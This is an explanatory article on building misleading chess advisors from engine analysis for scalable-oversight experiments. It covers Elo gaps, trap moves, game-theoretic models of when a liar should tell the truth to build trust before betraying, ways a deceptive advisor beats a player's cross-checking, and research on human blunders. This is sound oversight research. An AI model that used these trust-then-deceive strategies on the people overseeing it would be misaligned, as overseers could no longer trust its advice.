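# Building misleading chess advisors from engine analysis for AI oversight experiments

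## Chess engines and the role of a misleading advisor

A misleading chess advisor is a person or program that recommends moves to a player while trying to make that player lose. AI safety researchers are interested in such advisors for oversight experiments, which test whether people can judge or use the work of a system more capable than they are. Chess suits these experiments because engines such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero already play far better than any human. An engine searches ahead, scores moves and reports the best ones it finds, so an experimenter has to build the misleading advisor, for instance by using the engine to pick moves that look good to a person but lose, and then adding a convincing argument for each.

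Researchers build misleading chess advisors because people may not be able to fully check the work of some AI systems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Amodei and colleagues (2016) with the question of how people can supervise systems that may be too capable for them to tell whether an answer is correct. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models contests between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measures the gap between them in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. On this scale, a side with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91% of the points. According to the summary in *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time at a gap of 400 points, even with several overseers working in a chain.

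The experiment includes a misleading advisor so that players have to judge the advice they receive. If every advisor were honest and much stronger than the player, the best policy would be to obey, and a player who followed every recommendation without thinking would do as well as one who weighed each carefully. The experiment would then measure how strong the advisors are and reveal almost nothing about the player's judgement.

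*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports an experiment in which four language-model agents discussed and voted on each move of a game against a weakened Stockfish. With four honest agents, the group's median final position was worth +198 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), or about two pawns ahead. Replacing one agent with a weak but honest player lowered this to +91, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing one with a liar, whose persuasive tactics the researchers had refined through many rounds of automated search, lowered it to −284.5. This suggests that a deceptive advisor can do more damage than a weak one, though each figure comes from only 20 games and the players were programs, not people.

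### The cast and the outcomes

The experiment needs a player, who receives advice and chooses the moves, and an opponent. It also needs an honest advisor, who wants the player to win, and a misleading advisor, who wants the player to believe the advice and lose. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed these roles under other names. The player may know the odds of facing a misleading advisor but does not know whether any given advisor is honest. In some versions the player has one advisor for the whole game, and in others several advisors argue at once.

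Miller and colleagues want the player and the opponent to be about equally strong without help, so that any effect of the advice shows up in the results. They also want to keep the opponent from adapting to the advisors' presence, partly because people will mostly ask a powerful AI about the natural world, which does not change its behaviour in response.

The result of a game is a crude measure of the advisors' effect, because a game has only one result for dozens of decisions, and a poor opponent can lose whatever the advisors do. Scoring each chosen move yields far more data. Le Mercier and colleagues recorded how often the group picked the best candidate move, along with the "centipawn loss", the gap in engine score between that move and the one the group picked. Miller and colleagues suggest a design that isolates the effect of the advice. The player commits to a move before hearing any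 advice, and afterwards may only keep that move or switch to a recommended one. An engine can then score both the initial and final moves, and the difference measures the effect of the advice.

Researchers can also ask the player to name the liar, and the answer may not agree with other measures, such as whether the player won. *Deception Chess* describes a game in which Alex, an amateur, beat a computer opponent with the help of three human advisors, two of them liars. Asked afterwards who had been honest, Alex put 70% on one of the liars. He had concentrated on judging the moves and had made little effort to test the people recommending them. This worked, but perhaps only because the opponent collapsed early. The liar he trusted had been giving mostly good advice and planned to betray him later. Alex's mistake would have mattered a good deal if there had been another game.

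### How far engines stand above people

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two numbers. If one player stands *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A 100-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.64, a 200-point lead gives 0.76 (calculated in notes from the University at Buffalo), and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000 (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*). ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 at 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura.

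Engines are off this scale, and it is hard to say by how much. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reported a rating of 3612 for Stockfish 18. The same version has 3829 on one of the lists published by Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, and 4093 on another; both of those lists use shuffled starting positions. The spread of almost 500 points for one program arises because an Elo number only means something within the pool of players that produced it, and these pools contain no people. The rating list at Stefan Pohl Computer Chess goes so far as to rename the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and sets Stockfish 19 at 3905. (Stockfish 19, the 2026 release, is up to 44 points stronger than its predecessor.)

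Taken at face value, the lowest of these numbers implies that Carlsen could expect about one point from a hundred games. The Stockfish FAQ explains that nobody can do much better than this sort of guess, because placing the engine on the human scale would require a person to play it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins. The exact gap hardly matters for an oversight experiment, because no human player can check the advisor by being better at chess.

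### What an engine reports

A chess engine takes a position and returns a list of moves with a score for each. To compute the scores, it examines its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It assigns a number to the position at the end of each line and assumes that both sides always choose what is best for themselves. It searches in rounds, looking one ply ahead in the first round (a ply is a move by one side) and one ply deeper in each later round. The number of the round is the depth. A complete search needs depth 9 to find a checkmate in five moves.

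Even at millions of positions per second, a complete search would stall around depth 8 or 10, because there are 20 legal moves in the starting position and usually more later on. Engines search deeper by dropping most branches early and following a few, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 examined about 1.5 moves per ply on average. Because of this pruning, an engine occasionally misses a short checkmate that a complete search would have found. A depth-12 search therefore does not cover everything that can happen in the next twelve plies, which matters when using a shallow engine search as a stand-in for a human looking a few moves ahead.

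By default, Stockfish finds one best move. A setting called MultiPV makes it rank several moves and give each a score and a "principal variation", the predicted line of play. Erhard Henkes posted an example in Hintze's forum thread, *Interpeting Chess Engine Analysis*, using the position after three moves of the Berlin Defence, a common opening. After Stockfish had searched about 700 million positions in seven and a half minutes, reaching depth 39, its top-ranked move was castling, with a score of 23 centipawns and a forecast of 19 wins, 980 draws and 1 loss per thousand games. The second-ranked move scored at least 14 centipawns.

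The Stockfish project advises against asking for more than one move when strength is the goal, because the extra moves take search time away from the best one. Someone building a misleading advisor can accept the weaker search, because an engine asked for enough moves lists every losing move in the position, how much each one loses, and the line of play that punishes it.

An engine's score for a move can change a lot as the search deepens. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) gives a famous example from the 2008 world championship match, in which Vladimir Kramnik captured with a knight on move 29 against Viswanathan Anand. Stockfish 6 scored the capture as good for Kramnik at every depth from 9 to 14. The score fell at depth 15, when the search found the refutation, the reply that shows a move to be a mistake. The refutation was a surprising knight move by Anand on the twelfth ply of the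 line, after which one of his pawns could not be stopped. Kramnik had not foreseen it and resigned immediately. A move like this, which scores well in a shallow search and badly in a deep one, is a trap.

### Centipawns and winning chances

The centipawn began as a measure of material, so that a lead of one pawn was worth 100. Modern engines have drifted away from this. Stockfish now scales its scores so that +100 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and notes from the University at Buffalo point out that each engine has its own scale. The usual remedy is to convert the score into a win probability, meaning the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Lichess, the chess website, uses a logistic curve whose benchmark is games between players rated about 2300. With *c* for the score in centipawns, its formula simplifies to

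$$W = \frac{100\%}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A level position gives 50%. A score of +100 gives 59%, +300 gives 75%, and +1000 gives 97.5%.

Losing 100 centipawns, the value of a pawn, lowers a player's win probability from 50% to 41% in a level position, but only from 97.5% to 96.5% at +1000. The curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends, since no advantage can push the chance of winning past 100%. Its slope is proportional to *W*(100% − *W*), which at 97.5% is about a tenth of what it is at 50%. A player who is already a rook and a knight ahead will nearly always win without the pawn. A misleading advisor should therefore give its bad advice when the game is close. Advice that loses 300 centipawns halves the player's chances in a level game, from 50% to 25%. When the player is ahead by 1000, the same loss lowers them by less than five percentage points, so the advisor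 risks its credibility for little effect.

The conversion depends on who is playing. When Stockfish plays itself, the side at +100 wins half the time and draws most of the other games, so its expected score is about 75%. For 2300-rated humans, who make more mistakes on both sides, Lichess's curve gives 59%. Regan found that the curve flattens only a little more for weaker players when the two sides are evenly matched. A large difference in rating shifts the curve sideways, which is another reason to give the player an opponent of similar strength.

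All these engine scores are estimates. For positions with very few pieces, an endgame tablebase gives the exact outcome under perfect play. It covers every position with up to, say, six pieces, and its entries are exact because programmers build it by working backwards from positions where the game is over.

### Which losing move?

Finding losing moves with an engine is trivial. A typical middlegame position has about thirty legal moves, and often more than half are bad. Most of these bad moves are useless to a misleading advisor because they give away the queen for nothing or ignore a threat that any club player would notice, and recommending one would end the advisor's influence at once.

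An engine's scores do not separate obvious blunders from the plausible bad moves that a misleading advisor needs. Leaving a knight where the opponent can take it might lose 300 centipawns, and a natural-looking attack that fails to one quiet reply six moves later might lose the same amount. The engine scores both moves the same because they are equally bad under best play. Lichess acknowledges this limit in explaining its accuracy scores: Stockfish can assess whether a move is sound, but not how difficult a good move is to find. Miller and colleagues argue that whether a move looks good depends on how people see chess rather than on the game itself.

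Kramnik's capture fooled both a shallow search and a former world champion, so search depth offers a hint about which losing moves people fall for. But it is only a hint. An engine examines millions of positions and discards nine-tenths of the branches by its own rules, so it does not overlook the same things a person does. A move can also tempt a club player for reasons the engine's score doesn't reflect at any depth, such as giving check, winning a pawn, or resembling a move that worked last week. An experimenter therefore needs evidence about people, from records of their games or from models trained to predict their moves.

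## What theory says a lying advisor must do

Miller and colleagues wanted a misleading advisor to learn its own methods through self-play, and did not plan to pick the losing moves themselves. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had learned chess this way, starting with only the rules and improving by playing against itself. In 2017 it beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

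### Training the advisors

The proposal calls for four programs to act as player, opponent, honest advisor and misleading advisor. At the start of each game, a secret random draw assigns the player one of the two advisors. The advisor sends a message before every move, and the experimenter decides whether it may contain one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. Both advisors have much more computing power than the player. The player has to be a program at first because training takes millions of games. People can take over the role later, and Miller and colleagues expect the advisors to keep learning from them.

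The opponent trains only against itself and does not learn from its games against the player. Making the two sides equally strong is difficult. If an experimenter trained one chess program, copied it, and then trained one copy with the advisors, that copy's own chess would probably change too, because skill at chess and skill at handling advice are hard to separate. Miller and colleagues would therefore test the two without advisors and adjust their computing power until they were equally strong.

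They also set the odds of the draw so that a player who always obeys does worse than one who always ignores the advice. The most important result would then be the chance of honesty below which the trained player ignores the advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20% for anyone hoping to use a powerful but untrusted AI.

In another version, the player hears from both honest and misleading advisors, most of them misleading, without being told which are which. Miller and colleagues were especially interested in having the two kinds of advisor debate while the player watched or moderated. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a related experiment with language models, in which the advisor is told the best action in advance and instructed either to recommend it or to steer the other model away from it.

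Even an advisor that plays perfect chess needs to understand people. With perfect play on both sides, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a perfect advisor knows which. But some drawn positions are so simple that no grandmaster would go wrong, while others put a person under severe pressure. Knowing that both are draws does not help the advisor tell them apart. An honest advisor could mostly get by without this knowledge. Miller and colleagues guess that a player who followed perfect advice would beat a world-class human in perhaps 99% of games, though they say it could be 90% or 99.9%. To do better, the advisor would have to learn which positions people find hard.

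The misleading advisor has to steer the game towards positions where a losing move will look good to this particular player. It can fail if the opponent misses the refutation, because the player may then notice the refutation in time and stop listening. The advisor can also fail by giving too much good advice to win trust, because the player may end up so far ahead that they need no further help.

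### When it pays to follow a possible liar

Suppose there are *N* closed doors with a prize behind one of them. The advisor knows which door it is, and the player may open only one. Let *p* be the probability that the advisor is honest, and suppose a misleading advisor always names an empty door. A player who opens the named door wins with probability *p*, and a player who picks at random wins with probability 1/*N*. Following the advice therefore pays whenever

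$$p > \frac{1}{N}$$

With ten doors, a player who is 80% sure that the advisor is lying should still open the named door, because a 20% chance is better than a 10% chance.

Bad advice does little harm here because the player had little chance to begin with. Chess is usually different. If the player's own move gives a win probability of *w*, honest advice gives *h* and misleading advice gives *m*, following blindly pays when

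$$p > \frac{w - m}{h - m}$$

Setting *w* = 1/*N*, *h* = 1 and *m* = 0 gives the rule for the doors. In a level chess game, *w*, *h* and *m* might be 50%, 59% and 25%, and the player should then obey only if the advisor is at least 74% likely to be honest. In a nearly lost position they might be 5%, 15% and 1%, which lowers the threshold to 29%.

Miller and colleagues point out that a player in a nearly hopeless position will take advice even from a probable liar, so taking the advice is not useful evidence of the player's judgement. They suggest tracking the player's own estimate of the winning chances and comparing it with whether the advice changes the player's move. They also suggest a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise the final score, so that the player nearly always has points left to lose.

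A liar who always names an empty door also gives the player information. A player who knows that the advisor is lying can rule out the named door and pick among the others, which raises the chance of winning from 1/*N* to 1/(*N* − 1). With two doors, the player wins every time. More generally, a player who avoids the named door wins with probability (1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1), which is better than guessing whenever *p* is below 1/*N*. So a constant liar's advice is useful at every value of *p* except 1/*N*.

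*Games With Oracles That Lie* (Regan, 2017), a talk on joint work with Richard Lipton, describes an old riddle about a fork where one road leads to death. The man standing there either always lies or always tells the truth, and the traveller may ask him one question. The traveller can ask, "If I asked you whether the left road is safe, would you say yes?" A liar would give the wrong answer to the inner question and then lie about that answer, so "yes" means the left road is safe whoever he is. Regan then allows the truth-teller a single lie, and the question no longer works.

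To give nothing away, the liar at the doors must sometimes name the right one. When *p* is below 1/*N*, the liar can make the advice worthless by naming the prize door with probability *q*, chosen so that

$$p + (1-p)\,q = \frac{1}{N}$$

With two doors and a 30% chance that the advisor is honest, *q* is about 29%. The named door then hides the prize half the time, so following the advice is no better than tossing a coin. When *p* is above 1/*N*, a liar who speaks only once should always lie.

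When a player knows that an advisor is lying, the advice rules out the recommended move. This helps very little in a position with thirty legal moves. But a club player is often deciding between two moves, and if only one is sound, a known liar's recommendation is as useful as an honest one because the player can choose the other move.

### Why a liar mostly tells the truth

A chess advisor gives advice dozens of times in a game, which gives a misleading one a stronger reason to tell the truth. Suppose the player initially thinks the advisor is equally likely to be honest or misleading, and sees after each recommended move whether it went well. Suppose also that sound advice goes well only 90% of the time, because the player sometimes mishandles it, and that false advice still goes well 30% of the time, because the opponent sometimes misses the refutation.

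By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the advisor is honest by the chance of that result under an honest advisor, divided by its chance under a misleading one. If misleading advisors lie on every move, one bad result multiplies the odds by 10/70, so the player's belief that the advisor is honest falls from 50% to 12.5%. A second bad result lowers it to 2%.

Now suppose that misleading advisors tell the truth on four moves out of five. Their advice goes well 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), so one bad result multiplies the odds that the advisor is honest by only 10/22, which leaves the player's belief in its honesty at 31%. Good results raise that belief again, and after five moves of which one went badly, it is 45%, close to where it started.

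Two mathematical papers work out how much a liar gains from this. They study a forecaster who repeatedly predicts a yes-or-no outcome by taking a weighted average of the predictions of two experts, one honest and one malicious. Each time an expert is wrong, the forecaster multiplies that expert's weight by a constant below 1. The honest expert is right with probability *μ*, and the malicious expert always knows the answer.

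*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) showed that if the malicious expert has to fix every answer in advance, lying every time is close to the best plan. Even so, it does little damage, because the forecaster soon ignores the malicious expert, follows the honest one, and ends up with the honest expert's error rate of 1 − *μ*.

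A malicious expert who can react to events does better than one who cannot. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves this with a simple strategy. The expert lies while trust is at a certain level. After a lie that lowers trust, the expert tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake and trust recovers, and then lies again.

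If the honest expert is right 80% of the time, and the forecaster starts with equal trust in the honest expert and the liar and halves an expert's weight after each mistake, the formula gives a long-run average error of 22.7% under this strategy. The error is 20% when the liar lies every round, even though this strategy involves lying in only one round out of five. Bayraktar and colleagues also proved that no strategy for the liar can push the error above 1 − *μ*², which is 36% in this example, and that an adaptive version of the weighting rule is the best possible for the forecaster in the long run.

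A gain of 2.7 points is small, but every round in this model counts equally. In chess a single move can decide the game, so choosing the right moment to lie should help a good deal more. Sobel (1985) modelled the same behaviour in economics in *A Theory of Credibility*. When nobody can be sure of an advisor's motives, the advisor becomes credible by being reliably accurate, and can sometimes gain by using that reputation to deceive. The liar whom Alex trusted in the *Deception Chess* game had a similar plan.

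### Why honest advisors have trouble proving it

An honest advisor wants to do something that a liar would never do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with another door game, in which the player opens two doors in turn, with a tip before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small one, and the rest are empty. An honest advisor names the great prize first. A misleading advisor would never do that, because the trust it gained would only help it keep the player from the small prize. So a player who finds the great prize can safely follow the next tip. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, meaning that the two types of advisor behave differently and the player can tell them apart.

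Miller and colleagues then add a trap behind one of the doors. It goes off only if the player opens that door second, and its harm far outweighs the benefit of the great prize. The liar is now willing to let the player have the great prize in order to be trusted on the second tip. The liar will copy whatever an honest advisor does to earn trust, so the player cannot tell them apart (a pooling equilibrium).

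Chess looks more like the game with the trap. A sound move usually just keeps the position as good as it was, while one blunder can lose the game, so a lying advisor can recommend many sound moves and still make the player lose.

An honest advisor also has the problem that the best move often looks wrong. Miller and colleagues cite John Nunn's study of computer-solved endgames, where perfect play can seem weird to a person. Suppose the player expects 20% of an honest advisor's moves to look wrong, and 40% of a liar's. If the player starts out 50% sure that the advisor is honest, one strange recommendation lowers that to 33%, even if it was the best move on the board. The honest advisor may do better to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player can understand.

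This assumes that liars recommend strange moves more often than honest advisors do, but a skilled liar picks moves that look natural, so it may recommend fewer. A player who knew this would treat strangeness as a sign of honesty, and the liar would respond by recommending strange moves. The player can't tell whether an advisor is lying from how a move looks, because a misleading advisor can send any message that an honest one can.

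### Playing the advisor against itself

Players can also test the advice instead of judging how it looks. Lipton and Regan (2015), in *Playing Chess With the Devil*, asked how a weak player could get better chess out of a program than the program plays by itself. They had been watching "freestyle" tournaments, where people may consult several programs during a game. Teams of humans and computers had done better there than computers alone, and one three-time winner had no chess rating.

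Their first puzzle concerns Alice, who has a program that plays perfectly except in one position, where it picks a losing move although a winning one exists. To keep things simple, every game ends in a win or a loss. Alice does not know where the flaw is, and she can't tell who is winning until a game is almost over. But she can set up any position and let the program play both sides to the end. Before each move, she does the following:

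1. She tries every legal move on a spare board and has the program finish each game against itself.
2. If the program's recommended move leads to a win for her, or if every move leads to a loss, she plays the recommended move.
3. If the recommended move leads to a loss and some other move leads to a win, she plays the other move.

Lipton and Regan call the pattern in step 3 an "error signature". If the program makes its one mistake in the current position, it plays all the trial games perfectly. The recommended move then loses and a better one wins, which produces the signature.

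The signature can also appear because the flaw is in one of the trial games. If it is in the game that follows the recommended move, the other trial game is free of errors, so the move Alice switches to really wins. If it is in the game that follows the other move, the recommended move really loses. The program made no mistake in choosing that move, so Alice's position was already lost and switching does her no harm. A bad recommendation can get past the test only if the program errs twice, which the puzzle rules out.

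To help Alice choose a move, the program has to play as many moves as the number of legal moves times the length of the remaining game. With thirty legal moves and eighty plies to go, that is about 2,400 moves. This is a lot, but it grows only in proportion to the length of the game.

Two flaws are enough to break the proof. If the recommended move is bad and the program errs again in the trial game, the bad move seems to win and no signature appears. Lipton and Regan think that Alice can handle two flaws if they are "related", meaning that one position can arise from the other without any mistakes in between. She looks for the signature at every position along the trial game, and her work grows with the square of the game's length. They had no proof for unrelated flaws.

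Lipton and Regan also gave Alice two programs, one perfect and the other with up to two flaws, without telling her which was which. If she has two legal moves and the flaws are related, she can run both programs from both resulting positions and follow any verdict they share. The programs must agree about at least one move, because disagreeing about both would take two unrelated errors. Lipton and Regan left open the cases where the flaws are unrelated, where both programs have many flaws, or where Alice has a third program.

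No one solved the problem in the comments on the post, but Regan presented a partial solution in the 2017 talk. If a program makes at most *k* errors in the positions that can follow the current one, a player can use it to play perfectly, in time that grows exponentially with *k* and with the maximum length of the game, *h*. With two programs that have at most *k* errors between them, the player can use each to check the other, and the time falls to the order of *h*<sup>*k*</sup>. For a game of 80 plies, this is about half a million steps with three errors and more than three billion with five.

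### Cross-examining a liar

All these results assume that the program errs in a fixed set of positions, no matter who is asking or why. Lipton and Regan write that the program is "not trying to out-psych Alice".

A misleading advisor built from an engine could easily have the same weakness. Suppose an experimenter sets it up to recommend a trap occasionally and the engine's best move otherwise. A suspicious player asks the advisor how the opponent should reply to the recommended move. If the move is a trap, the advisor gives the engine's best reply, which is the refutation, and so exposes the lie. To prevent this, the experimenter has to make the advisor keep up the lie in every position that follows the bad move.

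A lying advisor that notices the checking needs only one more lie to pass Alice's test. It recommends a weak reply for the opponent, so the bad move goes unpunished in the trial game and no error signature appears. But the player can also ask what would happen if the opponent played something else. One of the alternatives refutes the bad move, so the advisor has to lie again about what follows that reply. Each round of questions brings the player closer to a position where the damage is obvious, such as a lost queen. However, following every branch would take too long because it amounts to searching the whole game.

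A player with one honest and one misleading advisor can find a safe move by running two trial games. Each game starts with one advisor's move, and that advisor then plays the player's side against the other advisor. If the honest advisor plays perfectly, its own move gets at least the best result the position allows, and a bad move from the liar gets a worse one. The player then chooses the move that did better, and if they did equally well, either is safe. This requires no chess skill and works however the liar behaves.

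Miller and colleagues make a similar point about a different task, in which the player picks inputs to a mathematical function and receives the output as a payoff. If the player can easily compute the output, a misleading advisor can only waste a little of the player's time. Chess with unlimited trial games would be close to this, and the experimenter would learn little about the player's judgement. The experimenter therefore has to limit checking with a clock or a fixed number of questions. A liar who knows the limit can then look for a bad move that takes slightly more checking to refute than the limit allows.

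## Which losing moves people find attractive in recorded games

Recorded games show how much people check their moves and which bad moves they fail to catch. Public servers hold hundreds of millions of games, and an engine can score every move in them. Some researchers track how a move's score changes as the engine searches deeper. Others count errors in endgames that computers have solved, or train networks to predict the next human move.

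### Swing

Biswas and Regan (2015), in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, wanted a number for how far a move's standing among the other moves changes with depth. They had Stockfish score the moves in each position at every depth from 1 to 19. For move *i* at depth *d*, they first compute a shortfall, which measures how far the move's score *v*<sub>*i,d*</sub> lies below *v*\*<sub>*d*</sub>, the best score of any move at that depth:

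$$\delta_{i,d} = \int_{v_{i,d}}^{v^*_d} \frac{1}{1+|x|}\,dx$$

The fraction makes a loss count for less when one side is already far ahead. With scores in pawns, a move that takes a player from 0 to −3 has a shortfall of 1.39, but a move that takes a player from +10 to +7 has one of only 0.32. The swing of a move then compares its shortfall at each depth with its shortfall at the final depth, *D* = 19:

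$$\text{sw}(m_i) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \left(\delta_{i,d} - \delta_{i,D}\right)$$

The swing is positive when a move looked worse in the early rounds than it turned out to be, as a good sacrifice often does, and negative when it looked better, as a trap does. Giving away the queen for nothing has a swing near zero because the engine scores it very low almost from the start.

In a level position, a move that ties for best through depth 14 and then scores three pawns worse from depth 15 on has a swing of 14 × (−1.39), or about −19. If the engine had found the same flaw at depth 3, the swing would be only −2.8. Swing combines how much a move loses with how long the loss stays hidden, so very different mistakes can have similar swings. A three-pawn loss that appears at depth 5 has a swing of −5.5, and a half-pawn loss that appears at depth 15 has a swing of −5.7.

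Kramnik's losing capture against Anand, 29.Nxd4, looks bad at first, then good, then bad again as a player calculates further. Regan's *Depth of Satisficing* works through the line. A beginner might reject the capture because Black's queen can take the knight. A strong player sees that 30.Rd1 then attacks the queen and the knight behind it. After 30...Nf6 31.Rxd4 Nxg4 both queens are gone, and after 32.Rd7+ Kf6 33.Rxb7 Rc1+ 34.Bf1 White has won back the piece and is a pawn ahead. This is a natural place to stop calculating, because the captures and checks seem to have run out. But Black then plays 34...Ne3, and if White's pawn takes the knight, Black recaptures with a pawn that White cannot stop from queening.

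Stockfish's scores went through the same stages, with the capture scoring badly at first, well from depth 9 to depth 14, and badly again after that. So it was a trap only for someone who looked far enough to see the point of 30.Rd1 but not far enough to see 34...Ne3, and a weaker player might have been safe from it. The low scores before depth 9 also cancel part of the capture's negative swing, so a single total can understate this kind of trap.

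### Where players stop looking

Biswas and Regan took the term "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on an option that is good enough. When a player makes a mistake that the engine ranked first in some early rounds, the player's depth of satisficing is the last depth before the engine exposes the mistake. For Kramnik's capture, that depth is 14.

Many mistakes never rank first at any depth, so the two researchers also worked with averages. For players of a given rating, they took the positions where the chosen move had a negative swing. At each depth, they compared the average shortfall of the chosen moves with that of the moves the engine finally ranked first. At low depths the mistakes often look better than the correct moves. The depth at which the two averages cross is the group's depth of satisficing.

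Biswas and Regan applied this method to more than 1.08 million moves from over 17,500 games played between 2010 and 2014, using two engines, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 9. With both engines, the crossing depth rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to barely above 10 for the best players. A computer reaches depth 10 in milliseconds. *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data* (2016), their conference paper on this work, points out that the method tells strong players from weak ones using only their mistakes. The crossing depth was also lower on moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than on moves 9 to 25.

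The ten-ply figure is an average over mistakes, so grandmasters may sometimes look further ahead. Kramnik seems to have looked eleven plies ahead in that game and needed one more. Engine depth is also a poor measure of how far people look ahead, because engines skip most branches.

Regan first treated depth as a habit of the player, with each person's depth varying randomly around a typical value from move to move. The fits were unstable, and the estimated depth often drifted towards zero regardless of the player's strength. Biswas proposed that the position influences where a player stops. On this view, Kramnik had a reason to stop checking because the capture kept looking good for six depths in a row. This is plausible, though the game records can't show what he was thinking. If it is right, a losing move is most tempting when its advantage holds steady over many depths before the refutation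 appears.

### Good moves that look bad

Biswas and Regan also counted how often players found the engine's best move, grouped by the swing of that move. They used tournament games from 2006 to 2009 between players of almost equal rating, and all 900 games of the 2013 World Blitz Championship, where players had an average rating of 2611 and three minutes each plus two seconds per move. The percentages below come from their counts.

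| Swing of the best move | Players rated 2200 | Players rated 2700 | World Blitz 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 62% | 72% | 60% |
| 1 to 2 | 35% | 45% | 32% |
| 2 to 3 | 28% | 35% | 26% |
| 3 to 4 | 24% | 33% | 21% |
| 4 to 5 | 21% | 29% | 18% |

These figures show that players usually miss a strong move whose value takes a while to appear. They do not measure how often players fall for a bad move that looks strong, but the two are indirectly connected. When the best move looks poor at first, another move looks better, and most players choose it. Players are therefore more likely to accept a misleading advisor's suggestion when the value of the sound alternative is hard to see.

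High-swing positions could also be harder in other ways. Biswas and Regan defined separate measures of complexity and difficulty, found similar declines with each, and did not try to separate the two. They did control for move quality by looking at cases where the engine scores two moves as equal at the final depth. Players choose the first-listed move 58% of the time and the second 42%. The first-listed move also tends to have the lower swing, averaging 1.27 against 1.99. Since the moves are equal in quality, something else draws players to the first one, and a reasonable guess is that it looks good early in the engine's search.

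### How often traps occur

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, used a much stricter definition of a trap, under which a player is at risk if some legal move would let the opponent force a win within a few plies. They searched for such moves in 200 grandmaster games, at the positions reached after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies. After 47 plies, about 12% of the positions contained one. The rate was somewhat higher, up to 15%, in games where a program chose a third of the moves at random.

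This count doesn't measure whether anyone would fall for the moves. Some of them allow an immediate checkmate that any club player would see, and such moves are rarely tempting. The definition also leaves out moves like Kramnik's, which lose only after a long line or give up material without allowing a forced mate.

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, a second 2010 paper by the three researchers, relaxes the definition to describe "soft traps", where the wrong move gives the opponent a guaranteed way to gain a significant advantage. They searched 50 complete grandmaster games at depths 2 and 8, and 52% of the games had at least one position where the searches disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. By this measure, an advisor waiting for such a position would find none in almost half of these games. Weaker players probably reach more of these positions,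 but the sample contains only grandmasters.

A program can also miss a trap because of the way it searches. The first of the two papers tests UCT, a search method that spends most of its effort on promising lines and averages the results. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use relatives of this method, guided by neural networks. In one position, UCT gave a move that lost by force a value of −0.066, almost the same as the −0.056 it gave the move it rated best, on a scale where a certain loss is −1. Even with ten times the computation that a full search needed, it did not reliably find the refutation of traps like this, because it spent much of its time exploring plausible lines far beyond the short forced win.

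### Endgame blunders

All of this depends on an engine's scores, which are estimates. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by studying positions with at most six pieces, where a tablebase gives the exact result. They counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by top tournament players.

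They describe the danger of a position by its "blunder potential" *β*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A player choosing at random would blunder at rate *β*. Real players do much better, and a simple model fits them well, in which a person is *c* times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder:

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\,\beta}$$

The best fit is *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the tournament players. When half the available moves are blunders, the formula gives an error rate of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the tournament players. When nine out of ten are blunders, it gives 38% and 8%.

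How often players blundered depended far more on the position than on the player. Raising *β* by 0.2 increased the blunder rate by more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at *β* = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at *β* = 0.3. In three-minute games, the time left on the clock made little difference until a player had only about ten seconds. Players who thought longer about a move blundered more often, even in identical positions, probably because they were already unsure what to do.

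Anderson and colleagues trained a program to tell blunders from sound moves in a set with equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when given only the difficulty of the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time remaining. Adding ratings and time to difficulty didn't improve on 75%. Ratings were more useful when the position was held constant, with an average accuracy of 62% across 25 common positions.

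In another test, 720 chess players from two internet forums looked at pairs of positions and said in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, while the program was right 79% of the time on the same kind of question. Choosing misleading moves by eye may therefore be unreliable.

In several of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The stronger players were not gambling on a later mistake by the opponent, because in each of these examples they already had a forced win and could at worst draw. Anderson and colleagues do not explain this result. Perhaps some positions resemble a pattern that only better players have learned but that doesn't apply there, similar to Kramnik's case. Whatever the cause, an experimenter can't assume that a move that fools a player rated 1800 will also fool one rated 1200.

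Blunder potential measures how many ways a player can go wrong, but it doesn't predict which one they will choose, and it covers only endgames.

### Networks that predict human moves

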